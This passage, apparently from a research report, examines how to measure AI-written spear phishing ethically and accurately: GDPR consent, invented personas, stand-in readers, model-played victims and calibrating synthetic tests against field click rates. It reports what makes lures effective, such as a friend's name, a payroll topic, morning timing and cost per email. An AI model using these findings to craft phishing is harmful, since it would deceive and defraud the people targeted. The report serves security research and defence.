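However, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a project needs new consent if it goes beyond what people could reasonably expect when they signed up. Members of a panel on "online communication" would be unlikely to expect deceptive emails based on their hobbies. Asking them for new consent would alert them to the test, so the original form would have to mention simulated phishing.

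A team that already knows what it wants to do is better off asking for specific consent and leaving the date open. The form could say that the university will use the answers to write simulated phishing emails and will send at least one within the next 12 months. This states the purpose honestly, and volunteers can't stay on guard for a whole year. They would get about as much warning as many employees do. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), for example, staff knew that their company might send them simulated phishing emails but not that a study was under way. The volunteers would still know that their own details might appear in a lure, which those employees had no reason to expect.

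With the volunteers' agreement, the team could also replace a random share of their answers with the kinds of mistakes that a search produces, such as a former job title or a namesake's hobby. Comparing the click rates would show how much each kind of mistake reduces an attacker's success. Because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, the team should mark the false details in its records and delete them after the test.

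Volunteers can also help a team find out whether wrong details make people suspicious, which the anonymous clicks at Braunschweig could not show. They can allow the team to link their clicks to their profiles under a code, and correct the profiles line by line at the debriefing.

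## Invented targets and readers who are not the target

Volunteers still receive a lure. Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone if they never send the lures to the people they describe and instead have other people or a model judge the emails. The target may be a real person who never hears about the study or an invented one, and the law treats these two cases very differently.

### Real profiles, unsent lures

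An early example is Julian Hazell's 2023 paper *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*. Hazell had OpenAI's models write emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, using biographies that a model had compiled from their Wikipedia pages. He sent none of the emails, so the paper showed that each one cost a fraction of a cent to generate but did not test whether the politicians would click.

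In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) needed realistic spear phishing to test email filters. They took the profiles of 681 researchers from ORCID, a registry where academics list their jobs and publications, and had a model write 30 invitations for each. They discarded 5,758 of the 20,430 emails because the organisations that had supposedly sent them did not exist. The remaining 14,672 form the SpearMail collection. Of these, 98% refer to the target's research area and 54% mention at least one of the target's publications.

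*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used more private material. A team from Texas and Louisiana sampled 200 public Instagram accounts, saved 3,268 posts from a single year and had five models write 17,916 emails. The models searched the posts for places, relationships, interests, moods and events such as birthdays. The account holders received none of the emails, and 70 paid readers judged a small selection of them.

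Not sending the lures spares the targets the deception, but each earlier step still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. In all three projects, someone copied details about named people, had a model analyse them and produced new text about those people. Hazell's politicians had deliberately made their party membership public, but other people write Wikipedia pages, so the politicians did not necessarily choose to publish everything else on those pages. The ethics approvals described in the two later papers cover the people who received or judged emails, but do not mention the 881 people whose profiles supplied the details.

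Neither of the later teams worked in the EU, so the GDPR would apply to them only if their profiling counted as monitoring people in the EU. It would clearly apply to a European university that copied either design.

If the team doesn't send the lures, it also has no test that early notice could spoil, so it loses its best excuse for not telling people it has their data. It would normally have to inform them within a month of obtaining the data. It could still claim that this would take disproportionate effort, but that would be hard to defend for 681 academics, whose work addresses are usually easy to find.

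The unsent emails are also a risk, because a thief could send them. Liu and colleagues therefore share SpearMail only with vetted researchers who sign an agreement. This is a sensible precaution, but under the GDPR each transfer would be a further disclosure of personal data, which the team would have to justify and explain to the people concerned.

### What ORCID's terms permit

Liu and colleagues write that they complied with ORCID's terms of use and with "the public-data provisions of the EU GDPR". They have a good case on the terms, because ORCID's *Terms and Conditions of Use* let anyone copy, store and distribute data that a researcher has marked as public, even for commercial purposes. According to ORCID's *API tutorial read data on a record*, programmers don't need the researcher's permission to read such data. The terms prohibit spam, injurious uses and violations of privacy rights.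 An email that never leaves a research server would hardly count as spam, although sending it to the researcher it describes might.

The claim about the GDPR is much weaker, because the regulation has no general exemption for public data. Article 9 lifts its ban on processing sensitive data when people have manifestly made that data public, but the GDPR's other rules still apply. For data from public sources, Article 14 adds a duty to inform people and does not give permission to use the data.

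ORCID's licence means that ORCID will not object to the copying, but it does not give the person who copies the data a lawful basis. The licence also does not amount to the researchers' consent, because consent must be specific and revocable, and the licence is irrevocable and covers almost any use.

ORCID treats its records as personal data. In its privacy policy, ORCID (2024) accepts that the GDPR applies to its processing. In guidance for publishing service companies, it expects whoever registers for access to public records in certain cases to be "prepared to take responsibility for the personal data obtained".

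ORCID's terms can still help a team that relies on legitimate interests, because they include a warning to researchers that strangers may reuse their public records. A team that uses ORCID therefore has a better argument about reasonable expectations than one that uses Instagram. But Liu and colleagues concede that the researchers did not anticipate this particular use, and say they therefore stored the emails under internal codes. The codes offer little protection when an email mentions a publication, because anyone can search for the title and find its authors.

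### Making up a person

A team can invent a target by hand, ask a model for one, draw one from population statistics or alter a real profile.

Writing a persona by hand takes time, but the team knows where every detail came from. A model can produce hundreds of personas in minutes, but they may resemble one another, and the model may reproduce a real person from its training data. Sampling from population statistics gives a more realistic mix of people, but the team has to sample related attributes jointly to avoid implausible combinations, such as a 22-year-old professor. Altering a real profile is the most realistic method because it preserves the oddities of an actual career, but it is also the most likely to leave the team with personal data.

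The relevant guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft of 7 July. The public could comment on it until 30 October, according to Iceland's Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026). The draft starts with two questions: whether the information relates to a real person, and whether anyone can identify that person. Information about an entirely invented persona normally doesn't relate to a real person, so the second question doesn't arise. If the team started from real people's data, the draft's three tests help establish whether any of those people are still recognisable.

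Suppose the team makes two personas. For the first, it draws a lecturer's age and subject from national statistics, picks a first name and a surname separately from lists of common names, and adds an invented university and a popular hobby. The result is a 44-year-old geographer who sings in a choir. For the second, it takes the real lecturer's profile and changes her name, age and university. It keeps her research on peat drainage, the title of a talk she gave at a workshop, and her charity run for multiple sclerosis research.

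| Test | Geographer drawn from statistics | Altered profile of the real lecturer |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out: does a unique combination of details belong to one real person? | No. The combination may be unique in the file, but it was not taken from anybody. | Yes. Probably nobody else studies peat drainage, gave that talk and ran that race. |
| Linking: can someone connect the details with other records about the same person? | No. There are no other records about an invented person. | Yes. The title of the talk leads to the workshop programme, which gives her name. |
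| Inferring: can someone learn something about a particular person that general knowledge would not tell them? | No. At most, a reader learns that choirs are popular. | Yes. A reader who finds her may conclude that she has multiple sclerosis. |
| Result | Anonymous | Personal data, including data about health |

A persona that fails one test may still count as anonymous if the team can show that nobody with access to it could realistically identify the person behind it. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a team can first assume that everyone is equally able to identify people, and examine the actual readers only if the data fail under that assumption.

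The altered profile would still identify her even if only its actual readers were considered, since any of them could find her with a search engine. The EDPB warns against assuming that people lack the motivation to look, and it treats a contract forbidding them to do so only as a supplement to technical measures. Colleagues may recognise her without searching. According to the draft, AI agents are likely to make identification even easier, so a persona that is safe this year may need another check later.

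The EDPB also suggests a comparison that is useful for personas made from a dataset. The team removes one person's record, repeats the process and checks whether it can still draw the same conclusion about that person. If it can, the conclusion comes from the population at large. The geographer would barely change if one lecturer were removed from the national statistics, whereas the second persona could not exist without the real lecturer.

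Statistics can also fail this comparison if the groups are small. In one of the draft's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and gives the total pay of a team of five of them, so anyone who has both figures can work out what the sixth earns. A persona drawn from the university's own staff figures could describe the only soil scientist over 60. National tables with large groups are safer.

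The team could fix the second persona by dropping the charity run and the talk and replacing peat drainage with a subject that thousands of people study. But the team would still have collected the lecturer's real profile. The EDPB points out that anonymising personal data is itself processing and needs a legal basis, plus an Article 9 exception if the data are sensitive. Anonymising the profile at once and deleting the original would count in the team's favour when it weighs its interests against hers, but the collection would still count as processing.

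Even when a persona is fully invented, the team should search for its name and job, because an invented soil scientist may share a name with a real one. The team should also check whether anyone else in the lure is real. An email to an invented lecturer, written as if from a real professor, still contains the professor's personal data.

### Who judges the lure

In the closest imitation of a real test, participants respond to emails on behalf of an invented target. *Who Deceives Better* (Braakhuis, 2025), a master's thesis from Radboud University, introduced participants to a fictional person whose details resembled what strangers can see on Facebook and LinkedIn under the default settings. Participants then decided how to handle 14 emails to that person, seven genuine and seven phishing. Clicking, replying or downloading an attachment counted as falling for a phishing email, while investigating,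 ignoring, deleting or reporting it counted as detection.

One group saw lures written by the student researchers, and the other saw lures written by GPT-4o. The 156 people in the final analysis detected 71% of the lures on average. Detection was about 7 percentage points lower for the AI-written lures (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.7).

This is some evidence that the AI wrote better lures than the students, but it doesn't show whether personalisation helped, because both sets used the persona's details. Each set also contained only seven emails, so a few clumsy ones could account for the gap. The score excludes how participants treated the genuine emails, so someone who distrusted every email would have scored 100%. To test personalisation, a team could keep the design and give one group the same lures without the personal details.

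Asking readers to rate an email is simpler. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 70 readers each saw two genuine office emails, plus either three AI-written lures (half the readers) or three real phishing emails from an industry database (the other half). On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the AI lures an average suspicion score of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

The large difference has more than one possible cause. The real phishing emails came from a set that models had classified as spear phishing, but by the study's grading only 8.6% of that set was personalised and 51% read naturally. The readers therefore compared fluent, tailored emails with mostly untailored and often clumsy ones. Readers also tended to find the AI lures less suspicious when they found them more personal (a correlation of −0.49). But the same readers gave both ratings, so a generally good impression of an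 email could have influenced both.

Readers in the AI group found the genuine emails more suspicious (3.11) than the lures, which shows a basic weakness of this method. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a message about an internal matter there would look strange to anyone but its recipient. Conversely, a lure can look less suspicious to a reader than to its target, because the reader can't notice when it contradicts what the target knows.

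The team also removed personal identifiers from the emails before showing them to readers. This protected the account holders, but it weakened the personalisation and makes the use of real profiles harder to justify. Invented people with similar hobbies and trips would probably have worked just as well for this part of the study.

A third option is to let a model play the target. OpenAI has done this in its system cards, the safety reports that AI laboratories publish with new models. In its MakeMePay test, included in the 2024 system card for o1, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone with $100 to spend. The test records how often the second model pays and how much. However, the attack is not personalised to the victim, and it is a conversation rather than an email.

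In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), Kumarage and colleagues had models play victims with different personality traits. They generated more than 1,000 conversations in which attackers posed as recruiters, funding agencies or journalists to try to obtain sensitive information.

Experiments with simulated targets cost little and don't require deceiving anyone, but their results can look more certain than they are. Suppose a model plays a lecturer 1,000 times and clicks the phishing link 300 times. The usual 95% confidence interval for the click rate would run from 27% to 33%, but it would describe only how this model behaves under these instructions. Real lecturers might click far more or less often, and more runs would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to their click rate.

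The simulated person should also be invented. If the team gives the model the real lecturer's profile and asks whether she would click, the answer is personal data about a named employee, which her employer might well want to see.

In the last method, a model grades the email's qualities, and no target's reaction is needed. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, three models answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of the 17,916 emails, and no model graded emails it had written. Depending on which model had written them, 75% to 92% of the emails counted as personalised and 57% to 88% as having a credible sender. These figures describe the text and don't measure whether a target would act on it.

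### How well the scores match human behaviour

The best-documented check tested the model graders. Two people graded 150 of the emails for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, and the model graders' answers matched 97.75% of their 1,200 answers.

This figure overstates how well the models grade, because most answers were "yes". In the full set, the grading models answered "yes" about 90% of the time when each writing model has equal weight. If the 150 emails were typical, a grader that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the two people on about 90% of the answers. The number of faults the models missed is more informative. They answered "yes" 14 times when the people had answered "no", which would be roughly one fault in eight on the same assumption. Most disagreements concerned the sender's credibility, which probably matters a good deal to a recipient.

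Even if models graded texts exactly as people do, their grades might not predict clicks. In the German field test, a grader that measured only how much of the profile each email used would have missed the drop in clicks among people with the longest profiles.

Liu and colleagues did send some lures made in the same way as SpearMail. Three volunteers agreed to receive simulated phishing at unknown times and got 87 emails between them. None reported clicking or replying. This is weak evidence that the lures were harmless, because 87 emails to three people are not 87 independent tests. Even if 60% of recipients would eventually fall for one, all of a group of three would resist about one time in 16. The volunteers also knew that fake emails were coming, and 29 tailored invitations each may have made the test easy to spot.

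Neither Braakhuis nor *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compares its scores with real clicks on the same emails. A team could start with a generic lure, such as a password reminder that a university has already used in training. It could show the email to stand-in readers and simulated staff, then compare their responses with the recorded click rate. If a method cannot predict the click rate for a password reminder, there is little reason to trust it on a personalised email. A good match would be encouraging but would not test the effect of personal details. Tests of simulated targets should also use results that were not in the model's training data.

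### What invented targets can measure

Invented targets work well for questions about the model that writes the lure, such as whether it will write one at all. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, the number of emails generated from the same 200 accounts ranged from 1,423 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 5,045 for the same company's smaller Gemma. But the models could decline if an account offered too little material, so a low number may reflect thin profiles rather than refusals to write phishing emails. A team that invents its targets can remove this ambiguity by giving every persona plenty of facts, but it cannot find out whether a model would refuse more often if the target were a real person it recognised, such as a well-known politician.

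Invented people are also better than real ones for measuring how a model uses the facts it receives. The team knows every true fact about a persona, so it can count the facts that appear in the email and the details the model made up. The Instagram profiles contained an average of eight or nine named people, places and other entities. The emails contained between 17 and 50, but only one or two personal details came from the target's posts, and the model had made up most of the rest.

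Liu and colleagues chose researchers as targets partly because their public records let the team check objectively whether an email matched its target. An invented profile allows the same check without using anyone's data. Real records may still be better for testing filters, since actual careers are more varied than those a model invents. But a European team would have to show that this variety mattered to its results, because it must use anonymous data wherever such data would serve the purpose.

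Writing a spear-phishing email costs the same whether the target is real or invented. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* estimates this cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email, but its own figures for GPT-4 give a higher number. The model read an average of 553 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 208, which comes to about $0.012 at the quoted prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The difference would not deter a criminal, but it matters to anyone comparing the costs of different attacks. The estimate also excludes the cost of finding a target and checking the facts, neither of which is needed for an invented persona supplied as a finished profile.

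Testing an agent on an invented target normally doesn't show whether it can find the right person, because there is nobody to find on the open web. Researchers could partly solve this by building a small, closed imitation of the web with invented staff pages, club results and people who share a name. They could then count how often the agent combines two of these people into one profile or attaches an old job to the wrong one, without collecting any real person's details. The result would depend on how difficult they made the search, so they would also need to test the agent on a few consenting volunteers to see whether the real web is harder.

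A real target's ability to recognise details from her own life is even harder to replace. The participants in Nijmegen had read about the fictional person only minutes earlier and could check an email only against that description. A real lecturer knows whether she attended the workshop an email mentions, how its organiser usually writes to her and whether she has been waiting for a reply. That knowledge may help her spot a lure at once, or it may lead her to click.

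## How much of the effect of personalisation the substitutes miss

A substitute may lose the effect of details that only the target can recognise but keep other effects, such as the appeal of a topic in her field. How much a team misses by not testing real, unsuspecting targets therefore depends on the source of the personalisation advantage and how the team measures it.

### A ratio and a difference

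A team can express the personalisation advantage as the ratio of the click rate for personalised lures to the rate for generic ones, or as the difference between the two rates. If the rates are 10% and 4%, the ratio is 2.5 and the difference is 6 percentage points.

The percentage-point difference and the ratio can rank the same studies in opposite order. In the workplace survey by Francia and colleagues, 32% said they would open the link in the least detailed emails. The figure for the most detailed emails was 11 points higher, a ratio of 1.35. The like-for-like comparison at Braunschweig, with a baseline of 6%, found a smaller difference of 4.5 points but a larger ratio of 1.78.

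A high baseline explains much of this, because no click rate can exceed 100%.

| Generic click rate | If personalisation adds 6 points | If personalisation multiplies clicks by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% (ratio 2.5) | 10% (6 points more) |
| 20% | 26% (ratio 1.3) | 50% (30 points more) |
| 60% | 66% (ratio 1.1) | Impossible, since it would take 150% |

The difference between the two click rates is more useful to a security office that has to deal with every click, since 6 percentage points among 1,000 staff means 60 more clicks. The ratio is better for comparing groups with different email habits. If half the recipients never open their mail, both rates and their difference halve, but the ratio stays the same.

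Neither measure is much use for assessing an attacker who needs only one click. If staff respond independently, ten generic lures with a 4% click rate have a 34% chance of getting at least one click, and ten personalised lures with a 10% rate have a 65% chance. With 100 lures, the chance is 98% for generic lures and almost 100% for personalised ones. Personalisation therefore helps such an attacker most when they can reach only a few people.

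### Where the advantage comes from

For personalisation to work, someone has to find correct facts about the target and choose which to use, and the target has to recognise them. The lure may be more effective if it names somebody the target knows or arrives when they expect such a message, but mistakes make it less effective.

A personal detail can make an email's topic more interesting to the target, and it can also suggest that the sender knows them. A stand-in reader can judge whether a soil scientist would care about peat drainage, but only the person the detail describes can feel that the sender knows them.

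A name is the simplest personal detail, and using it may add little. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, sent 12 different emails to 7,041 staff of a German university hospital and measured the share who typed something into a fake login page and submitted it. Greeting people by their full name raised that share from about 25% by 2.2 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. Two changes that need no personal data had larger effects. A payroll topic added 5.5 points compared with a topic about email accounts, and sending the email in the morning added 5.6 points compared with the afternoon.

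The finding about names has limits. Among nursing and related staff, a name added 6.2 points. The researchers also tested ten features with only 12 emails, so they could not fully separate the effect of one feature from combinations of others. A name is much easier to find out than a person's research topic or the identity of a co-worker, so it may be less convincing.

Timing includes the recipient's circumstances as well as the hour of the day. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, deceived people in their real surroundings and found that insecure behaviour was associated with time pressure and with requests that matched their expectations. A stand-in reader is not waiting for a reply or under the same time pressure.

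Of the 329 comments on personal details that Francia and colleagues collected, 109 counted against the email, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant received a message about lesson plans but does not write any. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, for example because such a request would normally come by phone or through the office chat program. Somebody who does not work there would hardly notice that the channel was unusual.

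The table shows which parts each method preserves.

| Part of the advantage | Covert scraping | Volunteers | Stand-in readers | Synthetic personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding correct facts | Yes | Only if they permit a search | Only if the lure uses a real, searched profile | No, except on an imitation web |
| Choosing which facts to use | Yes | Yes, among the facts they allow | Yes | Yes |
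| The target's recognition | Yes | Yes, but they may remember supplying the facts | No | No |
| Relationships and timing | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| The cost of errors | Yes | With a search or deliberate mistakes | Hardly, since readers cannot spot most errors | The team can count errors but not their effect |

### An email from a friend

The clearest measurement of how much a relationship adds to the effect of phishing is much older than AI-written phishing. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) ran the experiment reported in *Social Phishing* at Indiana University in April 2005 and published the final version in 2007. They scraped social networking sites, built a database of tens of thousands of relationships and matched it with the university's address book.

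The researchers then sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend. Another 94 received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. The link led to a site that clearly did not belong to the university and asked for the student's university password. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the student entered a valid password, which their system checked but did not store.

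The email succeeded with 15 of the 94 students who received it under a stranger's name (16%) and 349 of the 487 who received it under a friend's name (72%). The success rate was 56 percentage points higher with a friend's name, or 4.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.2). Because the message was the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the friend's name much better than the Braunschweig test isolates the effect of its personal details.

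The size of the effect may not carry over to university staff today. The students were 18 to 24 years old, and the researchers chose them partly for how much they had published about themselves. Many did not know that anyone could fake a sender's address. But the stranger's university address may have made the control email more convincing, in which case an outside address would have produced a higher ratio.

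A lure with a wrong detail can still work, as a programming mistake showed. A third group was meant to receive a message forwarded by a friend, but each student instead got an email addressed to somebody else, with the student as its supposed original author. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their password. The rate in the main test was 72%, so the mistake may have reduced successes by about a quarter, although the forwarded message also differed in other ways.

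Invented targets cannot reproduce any of this, because a persona's friends are invented too. A team could reproduce it with volunteers by recruiting pairs of friends who both agree to take part.

The university's ethics board exempted the scraping from its oversight but fully reviewed the phishing and waived consent. The experiment sent phishing emails to 921 students and used the addresses of 810 others as apparent senders. After the debriefing, 30 people (1.7% of all participants) complained to the university's support centre and seven asked the researchers to exclude them.

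A blog for participants and others drew 440 posts in three days. Most supported the experiment, but some critics wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Many students believed the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Others understood that the details came from public pages but still felt the researchers had violated their privacy. Some of the people whose names appeared as senders thought their computers had a virus, and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily.

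The number of complaints probably understates how many people were upset. In the hospital test, of the 530 people who used the fake login page and answered a questionnaire, 60% said the simulation had left them moderately to extremely scared. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but few of them would have made a formal complaint.

### Why the published results have no common scale

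Heiding and colleagues recorded click rates of 12% for their control email and 54% for AI-personalised lures. The published rates at Braunschweig were about 4% and 10%. The first study used stronger models, which may explain part of the gap, but the tests also differed in almost every other way.

| Test | Recipients | Comparison lure | What counted | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
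| Jagatic and colleagues | Students without a warning | Same message from a stranger | Entering a valid password | 4.5 | 56 points |
| Heiding and colleagues, control email | Volunteers expecting marketing emails | Reworked spam | Click, per email sent | 4.5 (4.7 before rounding the rates) | 42 points |
| Heiding and colleagues, experts' email | The same | One invitation for the whole group | Click, per email sent | 1.0 | None |
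| Czybik and colleagues, like for like | Staff who knew of phishing training | Password reminder or survey invitation | Click, per email delivered | 1.8 | 4.5 points |
| Francia and colleagues | Paid participants who knew the emails were simulated | Email using only the workplace | Saying they would open the link | 1.35 | 11 points |
| Tolsdorf and colleagues, name only | Hospital staff | Greeting without a name | Using a fake login page | About 1.1 | 2.2 points |

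The population and the warning can affect the two click rates by different amounts. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the hospital, 31% of staff clicked and 26% went on to use the login form. The share of clickers who used the form ranged from 79% to 91% across the 12 emails, so one rate can't be converted into the other with a fixed factor.

The choice of control email is probably the biggest problem. The hospital emails contained no personal detail beyond a name, yet their click rates ranged from 21% to 44%. A team that used the weakest as its generic lure and the strongest as its personalised one would report that personalisation doubled the click rate, without having profiled anybody. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites a field test in which a threat about course registration got a 37.3% click rate, against an average of 13.3% across all the emails in that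 test. *Social Phishing* mentions a lure at West Point, the American military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from an invented colonel. Anyone who knows what students worry about could write such emails without looking up any individual student.

So a high ratio may mean only that the generic lure was poor, as the two rows for Heiding's study suggest. To measure the effect of personal details, a team has to keep the topic, sender and quality of writing the same and change only those details.

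### Ratings and role-play against real clicks

Stand-in readers would be a good substitute if their judgments predicted clicks. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, using 84 phishing emails that researchers had already sent to 158 people who did not expect them. In the laboratory, 97 students rated how suspicious emails looked, including a selection of these 84. Emails rated more suspicious had attracted fewer clicks, but the correlation was only −0.22, so the ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in how the emails ranked by clicks.

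The true relationship may be stronger, because noisy click rates would weaken the correlation even if the readers judged the emails well. Each email had gone to only about 40 people in the field, so a single click changed its rate by about 2.5 percentage points, and 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks. The emails were also adapted from spam, so the test does not show whether readers can predict the gain from personal details.

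Readers also behave differently if they know what the study is about. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people played the role of someone managing 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew took longer and handled the phishing emails better. They became better at telling phishing from genuine messages, rather than just distrusting everything. Telling people will exaggerate the advantage of personalisation if that skill works mainly on clumsy generic lures, but understate it if the skill helps them notice false details in personalised ones.

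What people say about themselves is not much more reliable, and can evidently overstate clicks as well as understate them. After the Indiana experiment, nobody on the blog admitted to having fallen for the email, and many wrote that they never would, which suggests that surveys can underestimate clicks. But in the survey by Francia and colleagues, 32% said they would open the link in the least personalised email, whereas 6% of comparable Braunschweig staff clicked on a generic one, though the people and emails differed.

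*SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, considers simulations in people's real working environment the most realistic method. It warns that decisions in email-management tasks may not reflect real behaviour, and lists six studies that measured susceptibility only through surveys. Ratings may be good enough to rule out hopeless lures before a field test, but they cannot yet replace it.

### Which way the substitutes err

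Substitutes probably understate the advantage of personalisation. A stand-in reader doesn't remember the events a lure mentions or know the friend whose name is meant to reassure the target. Removing names from a lure before readers see it also removes some of the personalisation. Volunteers who choose which details to disclose may leave out the ones that would work best. High baselines also limit the ratio of personalised to generic click rates. If 32% of readers say they would click on a generic lure, the ratio cannot exceed about 3.1, however good the personalised one is.

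One reason substitutes may overstate the advantage of personalisation is that the facts about invented people are always correct. Suppose a generic lure gets a 6% click rate, a personalised lure with correct facts gets 15% and one with wrong facts gets 2%. A test with invented people would find a ratio of 2.5 between the personalised and generic click rates. If an agent searching the real web gets the facts wrong for a quarter of targets, the average click rate for personalised lures falls to about 11.8% and the ratio to just under 2. These rates are invented, but errors would lower the ratio whenever they make a lure less effective.

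Attentive readers may also exaggerate the effect. Someone who is paid to study an email will notice that it mentions a particular research project. A lecturer with 60 unread messages may see only the subject line and miss the details further down. An experiment without a crowded inbox also leaves out the people who never open the email. That inflates the difference in response rates between personalised and generic emails but not their ratio, unless personal details in the subject line persuade more people to open the email.

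Personalisation may sometimes add little even on real targets. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, tailoring made AI comments only slightly more persuasive. The experts' invitation in Heiding's study and the names in the hospital emails also suggest a small effect. The Reddit result may not apply to phishing, however, because a political argument has to convince the reader, whereas a phishing email may only need to look as if it comes from someone who knows the target.

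Tests with stand-in readers probably understate the effect of details that suggest a relationship, such as a friend's name. Tests that use complete, accurate facts about the target probably overstate how well lures based on an automated search would work. The net error is unknown, because none of these studies tested the same personalised and generic lures on both real targets and stand-in readers.

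### Correcting a synthetic test with a small field sample

A team could measure the net error by running both kinds of test once, side by side, and then use the ratio between the two results to correct later synthetic tests. It could repeat the synthetic tests for every new model without sending anyone a lure.

Suppose 1,140 volunteers agree to receive simulated phishing at some point in the next year and to let the team search for information about them. The team sends a generic lure to a randomly chosen half and a personalised one to the rest. Meanwhile, 4,000 stand-in readers each judge one lure addressed to an invented lecturer. Both tests use the same model, topics, senders and types of detail. The numbers below are invented, but the field rates are close to those at Braunschweig.

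| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Field sample | 34 of 570 click on the generic lure (6.0%) and 60 of 570 on the personalised one (10.5%), a ratio of 1.76 |
| Synthetic test | 32% of 2,000 readers would click on the generic lure and 40% of 2,000 on the personalised one, a ratio of 1.25 |
| Correction | 1.76 ÷ 1.25 = 1.41 |
| Later synthetic test of a new model | Ratio of 1.40 |
| Predicted ratio in the field | 1.40 × 1.41 = about 2.0 |

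This estimate is less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 2.6 for the field ratio and 0.9 to 2.1 for the correction, so the team could not be sure that the synthetic test understates the advantage. The team's prediction for the new model could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.0. A field sample just large enough to detect the advantage is too small to correct another test accurately.

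The number of people required depends on the two click rates and the precision the team wants. If *g* is the generic click rate, *p* the personalised one and *f* the factor by which the field ratio may be off in either direction, each group needs about

3.84 × [(1 − *g*)/*g* + (1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ (ln *f*)²

people, where ln is the natural logarithm and 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence.

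| Click rates, generic and personalised | People per group for a factor of 1.5 | People per group for a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 10.5% | About 570 | About 1,870 |
| 20% and 35% | About 140 | About 450 |

Both rows have a ratio of 1.75, but the second needs only a quarter as many people because more of them click. A team with few volunteers should therefore choose a convincing generic lure. Even an unlimited number of stand-in readers would barely narrow the interval for the correction, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the field sample.

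The team could also send each volunteer several lures. If 285 people each received two generic and two personalised lures, they would supply 570 responses of each kind. The order should be random, because one lure may make people warier of the next. The team should also use many different lures, because the hospital results show how much a click rate can depend on the particular email. The calculation above leaves out variation between emails, so the real uncertainty is larger.

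The field test should last at least five days. In the hospital, the risk rose again on the working day after an email arrived and became very small only after four and a half days. A team that stopped counting on the first evening would miss the people who returned to the email later.

Even a correction that precisely predicts volunteers' clicks from stand-in readers' judgments may not apply elsewhere, because volunteers differ from unsuspecting staff. Sending volunteers and staff the same generic lure would measure only part of that difference.

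A correction measured in one workforce may also fail in another, or even in another department. In the hospital, sending an email in the morning instead of the afternoon added 13.5 points among medical staff but only about 1 point among nursing and related staff.

The team would need a separate correction for each kind of personal detail. One calibrated with research topics would be of little use for emails that appear to come from friends, where recognition probably matters much more. The team would also need a new correction if it switched its measure from clicks to passwords, or if the generic click rate rose so much that the ratio had less room to grow.

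A new model can make the correction out of date. Part of the correction accounts for mistakes the agent makes when searching, which the synthetic test does not include. If the next agent identifies people more reliably, the field ratio will rise while the synthetic ratio stays the same, so the old correction will be too low. If a model plays the readers, replacing it with a newer version changes the test that the team calibrated. The correction will also go out of date as people learn to expect personalised phishing.

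The team can partly test the correction before relying on it. It could calculate the correction from half of its lures, use it to predict the field results for the other half, and publish the prediction errors. With few clicks per lure, the team would have to predict averages for groups of lures. If the predictions fail even for the same volunteers in the same month, the team should drop the correction and report only the field result.
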